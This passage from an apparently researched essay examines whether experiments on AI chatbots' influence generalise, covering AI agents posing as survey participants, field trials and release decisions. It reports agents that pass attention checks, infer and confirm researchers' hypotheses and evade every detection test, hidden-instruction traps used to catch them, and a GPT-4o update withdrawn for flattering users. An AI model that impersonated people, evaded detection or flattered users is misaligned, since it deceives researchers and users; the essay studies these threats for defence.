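Results can also differ between countries. In Akbulut and colleagues' manipulation experiments, the results for India differed from those for the US or the UK in 22 of 24 comparisons. Part of this may be due to the materials, which the researchers adapted to each country. If Indians changed their minds about farm subsidies more than Britons did about a British policy, the Indians may have been more open to the chatbot or cared less about the question. Either way, a company can't assume that results from Americans will hold in India.

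### Participants who use AI, or are AI

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent that takes surveys while posing as a person. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 standard attention checks. It could also work out what a researcher hoped to find and give answers that confirmed it.

In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that completing one survey is much easier than keeping an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behavior across many studies. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but their point is reasonable. Westwood showed what an agent can do but did not establish how many are in use.

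Several groups have since tried to count them. In *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) ran the same survey on seven platforms. It included five tests that had caught every commercial AI agent working from simple instructions. A Prolific-funded study, described in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, used Prolific's own detector on responses from 13 suppliers. To look for people who get help from AI, Sehgal and colleagues linked the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT weekly to 712,930 of their study submissions.

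| Study | What it counted | Mechanical Turk | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | People who failed at least one of five AI tests | 41% | 6% (Prolific) to 20% |
| Prolific-funded study | Responses flagged by Prolific's detector | About 16% | Under 1% |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Submissions in which ChatGPT helped | Not studied | 1% (Prolific) |

Zhang and colleagues also gave their tests to 211 people in person, and 2.4% failed. If every agent fails and 2.4% of people do, a platform's failure rate should equal *p* + (1 − *p*) × 2.4%, where *p* is the share of participants who are agents. This gives about 4% agents for Prolific and 40% for Mechanical Turk. However, Prolific's failure rate was not reliably different from the in-person rate, and some people online may have failed because they looked up answers or pasted text.

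The Prolific-funded figures are harder to check. Westwood told Retraction Watch that the company has a financial stake in the result and has not opened its detector to outside researchers. Still, all the evidence suggests that agents are uncommon on Prolific, where Conlon and Schwardmann recruited their participants.

Help from AI is also rare on average, but unevenly spread. Five percent of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Assistance was more common in longer and better-paid studies. Many paid-stakes experiments are both, so the rate in an hour-long study like Conlon and Schwardmann's could be above 1%. The histories also covered only ChatGPT, and about three quarters of the workers used another AI service more than once a month. Workers had little to lose by using AI, since researchers approved 99.6% of the assisted submissions, including all 60 in which the instructions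 were known to prohibit AI.

A few AI-assisted answers add some error to most surveys, but in an experiment on what AI does to people they also weaken the comparison, because the control group is supposed to decide without AI. If a share *q* of that group secretly consults a chatbot with the same effect as the experimenter's, the measured effect is (1 − *q*) times the true one. This hardly matters at *q* = 1%, but at 20% a true convergence of 0.27 SD would be measured as 0.216 SD.

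AI agents in the treatment group can bias the result up or down. Suppose a chatbot raises people's gifts by an average of 20 cents, but one participant in ten is an agent. If the agents ignore the advice, the average rises by 18 cents. If they follow it and each give $1 more, the average rises by 28 cents, and the chatbot appears 40% more persuasive than it is.

AI answers are also more alike than people's. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models to name things like a color or a city. Two people gave the same answer 14% of the time, and two copies of the same model 58% of the time. If participants in a control group got their choices from the same model, they could make similar choices even when they had stated opposite leanings. The gap between the two sides would then shrink before the experimenter's chatbot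 could narrow it.

Researchers can make it harder for participants to use AI and look for traces of its use. In their Prolific study, Ballestero and colleagues blocked copying and pasting, recorded when participants left the browser tab, and hid instructions on the page that a person would not see but an AI might follow. In Zhang and colleagues' survey, checking for unusual typing patterns was the best single test. This test should suit chatbot experiments, because participants type whole conversations. Prolific's AI-assistance detector checks only open-ended answers, but about half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed formats.

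The cost of running AI agents also offers some protection against them, though perhaps less in paid-stakes experiments. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, an agent designed with full knowledge of the detection methods got past every one it tried to evade, but it cost $6.23 to run on a survey that paid $1. Participants in the dominated-fund experiment earned £4.46 on average, which is much closer to that cost, and agents are likely to become cheaper.

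Even an honest participant who works alone has been exposed to AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2026) uses "spillover" for changes in behavior that come from earlier AI use or from expecting AI to be involved. For example, someone may trust a partner less because they suspect the partner is a chatbot. The malaria-donation experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* addressed that suspicion by assuring participants that the study involved no deception and that the human advisers were real people.

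Researchers can't undo earlier exposure to AI in the same way. Many people in Conlon and Schwardmann's control group had been using chatbots for years and may already have picked up the chatbots' ways of arguing. The experiment therefore measures the effect of one more conversation, which may be much smaller or larger than the effect of long-term exposure to AI.

### From one conversation to a month

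In Kirk and colleagues' steering-vector trial, the relationship-seeking chatbots lost more than half of their early lead in engagement over twenty sessions. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while those of the relationship-avoiding chatbots rose by 0.19, so about half of the narrowing came from people warming to a chatbot they had found dull at first. A company that chose between the two after one session would overestimate how much its users would prefer the relationship-seeking one a month later.

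Attachment, by contrast, increased. Participants' sadness when the week's conversations ended rose by an average of 1.9 points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking chatbots. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. The effect of conversation topic also grew over time. In the first week, people who discussed emotional topics felt 4 points more comfortable sharing personal information than those who discussed policy, and by the fourth week the difference was 9 points.

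There is no general rule for converting a short-term effect into a long-term one. Conlon and Schwardmann found no clear trend over ten tasks, but those tasks took about an hour in total. Researchers could bring the same participants back each week to make new paid decisions with the same chatbot. They could then measure whether the convergence shrinks as people come to trust the chatbot or grows as they learn to correct for its flattery.

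Researchers have less control in longer trials over what participants do between sessions, including which other chatbots they use. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalized chatbots over time, repeated its analyses with an adjustment for how often people said they used AI, and the main results held. A chance difference in outside use is therefore unlikely to explain them, but the adjustment can't show how people with no other chatbot would have responded.

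### Choosing to ask, and what to ask about

Outside an experiment, people decide whether to consult an AI and how to word the question. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, found that GPT-5.2 recommended different shares of stocks to men and women. About two thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and one third because the model responded differently to prompts that were identical except for a gender label. Most conversations in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment began with the researchers' wording, which made them easier to compare but removed much of the variation in how people ask.

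The effects could be larger or smaller when people choose whether to consult the AI. Every investor in the fund experiment's chatbot groups had to talk to the chatbot, and bad advice lowered correct choices by about 29 percentage points. If half of a bank's customers opened its chatbot and responded in the same way, the average drop among all customers would be about 15 points. But customers who open it may be more trusting than those who don't, which would make the drop larger. Many people do seek this kind of help, and Greubel and colleagues cite a survey of 836 UK retail investors in which 54% had used AI for investment information.

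Conlon and Schwardmann tested only part of this selection. Participants could say which tasks they wanted to discuss but not how many, so the results don't show who would have skipped the chatbot altogether. They were less keen to discuss moral and strategic tasks. If that holds in daily life, chatbots may influence moral choices there less than an experiment that requires a conversation would suggest.

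The topic may matter even more. Agreeing to do more or fewer counting exercises has little bearing on most people's sense of who they are, while a vote, a divorce or a quarrel with a parent can affect it. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves warn that flattery may have stronger effects in such "identity-laden" areas. The unpaid experiments on gun control and personal conflicts also suggest this.

People in crisis differ even more from the usual participants. Suppose one user in 1,000 is vulnerable to a delusion that a flattering chatbot would reinforce. Even a representative sample of 1,510 people would include only one or two such users on average, and 22% of the time it would include none. Any harm to them would barely change the average result. Yet 33% of participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, mostly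 through general-purpose chatbots.

Expertise might protect people from bad advice, but Greubel and colleagues' experiment didn't test this, because the financial professionals in it gave advice rather than receiving it. To learn whether professionals resist a misleading chatbot, researchers would have to give them the investor's role.

### Levitt and List against Camerer

Economists have argued for two decades about whether behavior in the laboratory predicts behavior elsewhere. Levitt and List, in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), describe a person choosing an action *a* as maximizing

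U(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) = M(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + W(*a*, *v*)

W is the value of the money the person gains, which depends on the stakes *v*. M is the moral cost or benefit of the action, which depends on *v*, on social norms *n*, and on how closely others are watching, *s*. In a laboratory, the stakes are low and a researcher records every move, so M may count for more than it does in a market, which would make people look kinder than they are. Levitt and List add that the context differs, and that volunteers for experiments may differ from the people who work in a given market.

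One of their main examples was List's research on sports card dealers. In a controlled setting, dealers who received a generous offer usually gave a better card in return. In the ordinary marketplace, this response was much weaker among dealers who had little reason to protect a local reputation.

Camerer replied in *The Promise and Success of Lab-Field Generalizability in Experimental Economics* (2015) that most experiments are meant to test general principles, so they don't need to resemble any particular market. Researchers can also vary the scrutiny and the stakes in a laboratory, and many workers outside it have a boss watching them. When Camerer reviewed studies that had closely matched a laboratory task to a field setting, he found no replicated case in which the main result failed to carry over. He also argued that the evidence from the card dealers was statistically weaker than it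 had seemed.

For experiments on AI, the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Camerer's defense supports generalizing a principle well, such as that people discount flattery they expect. It gives less support for generalizing a specific estimate, such as a convergence of 0.216 SD, which a hospital or a bank would need to predict what its own chatbot will do.

Scrutiny could also affect the results of these experiments. People in Conlon and Schwardmann's chat conditions explained themselves in writing and knew that the researchers would evaluate how engaged they were. The control group had no conversation to evaluate. In the dictator game, being watched might make people more generous whatever the chatbot says, and the researchers would wrongly attribute the larger gifts to the chatbot. If being watched raised all gifts equally, the gap between opposite leanings would stay the same,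 so this problem affects convergence less than average generosity. Snowberg and Yariv found no sign that being observed changed behavior in their laboratory sessions, which is somewhat reassuring, but those sessions had no chatbots.

### Trials with real consequences

Camerer's argument relies on matched pairs of laboratory and field studies. Hardly any such pairs exist for AI advice, but researchers have begun to run the field studies.

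*Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports a month-long experiment in a large public hospital in China, covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits. The researchers let randomly chosen patients consult a chatbot and compared them with other patients of the same doctor. The chatbot's advice favored some kinds of decision over others, and each effect on care matched the direction of the advice, as in the fund experiment.

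In the hospital experiment, unlike the online ones, a patient who has read a chatbot's advice still has to persuade a doctor, and a doctor who hears the same request all week may start treating other patients differently. Suppose access to the chatbot raises the share of patients who get a certain test from 40% to 46%, but doctors' changed habits also raise it to 42% among patients without access. Comparing the two groups would then show an effect of 4 points instead of 6. The researchers designed the experiment to test for such spillovers.

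Control patients can also open a chatbot on their own phones. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists this kind of contamination among the main threats to such trials. It also warns that people who know they have been denied AI may try harder to compensate, which hides part of the AI's effect, or become discouraged and try less, which exaggerates it.

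*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial in Kenya that gave AI assistance to clinicians instead of patients. Researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 facilities to use electronic records with or without a language model, and followed 9,691 patients for two weeks. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the 95% interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial found no clear benefit and no sign that the AI was unsafe.

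The Kenyan trial measured what happened to patients after treatment decisions, so its apparently much weaker effect can't be compared directly with the 20-point swings in people's choices in the fund experiment. Suppose the AI changes one treatment in five, and one in 50 of those changes prevents a failure. The failure rate would fall by only 0.4 percentage points, from 2.0% to 1.6%, and a trial of this size would usually miss it. A large effect on decisions can therefore come with a tiny effect on health, which is one reason to record both.

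Evidence from finance again suggests that other people affect how much influence AI has. Greubel and colleagues cite research by Yang and colleagues in which involving a human adviser could make customers more willing to follow AI-generated advice. An experiment in which people talk only to a chatbot might then underestimate the chatbot's influence at a bank where an employee passes on its advice.

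Researchers could pair a small-stakes test with a real medical decision by giving patients in a waiting room a paid task about a hypothetical illness, using the hospital's own chatbot, and then observing the same patients' consultations. If the patients whom the chatbot swayed in the task were also the ones who asked their doctor for something different, small-stakes tests would become much more useful for predicting medical decisions.

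### Deciding whether to release a model

Developers have to decide before any such trial is possible. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it could systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, enough to cause severe harm on a large scale. In its November 2025 framework report on Gemini 3 Pro, the company concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

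That report drew on experiments with people. Akbulut and colleagues write that their paper gives the methods behind the report and expands on its results, adding counts of manipulative cues and detailed findings by topic and country. Outsiders therefore got much of what they needed to judge the evidence only after the release.

There is no formula for extrapolating from these experiments to severe, large-scale harm, so someone has to judge how different the two situations are. The participants made decisions about a few dollars after a few minutes of conversation, while the threshold concerns something closer to an election or a bank run.

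The experiments are better suited to comparing models. If a new model sways people no more than one already on the market, releasing it probably adds little risk of this kind, whatever the absolute level. But a company that compares each model only with the last could miss a gradual rise. Five successive releases, each 5% more persuasive than the last, would add up to a 28% increase, even though each step might be too small to detect. Akbulut and colleagues' information cards could help because the company can keep them the same from one model to the next.

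OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion from the risks tracked by its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, saying it would address it through its usage policies and rules for model behavior. The same month, it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), automated tests had looked good and users in a small live trial had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers thought its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later said it would add such a test to its release process.

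That live trial was a field experiment with real users, so neither an unrepresentative sample nor an artificial setting explains its failure. It mostly measured whether people liked and used the model. A company could run the same kind of trial with volunteers who agree to report what they decided after asking for advice, such as whether they bought the fund or saw the doctor. It could then compare the decisions of people who used the new model with those of people who used the old one.
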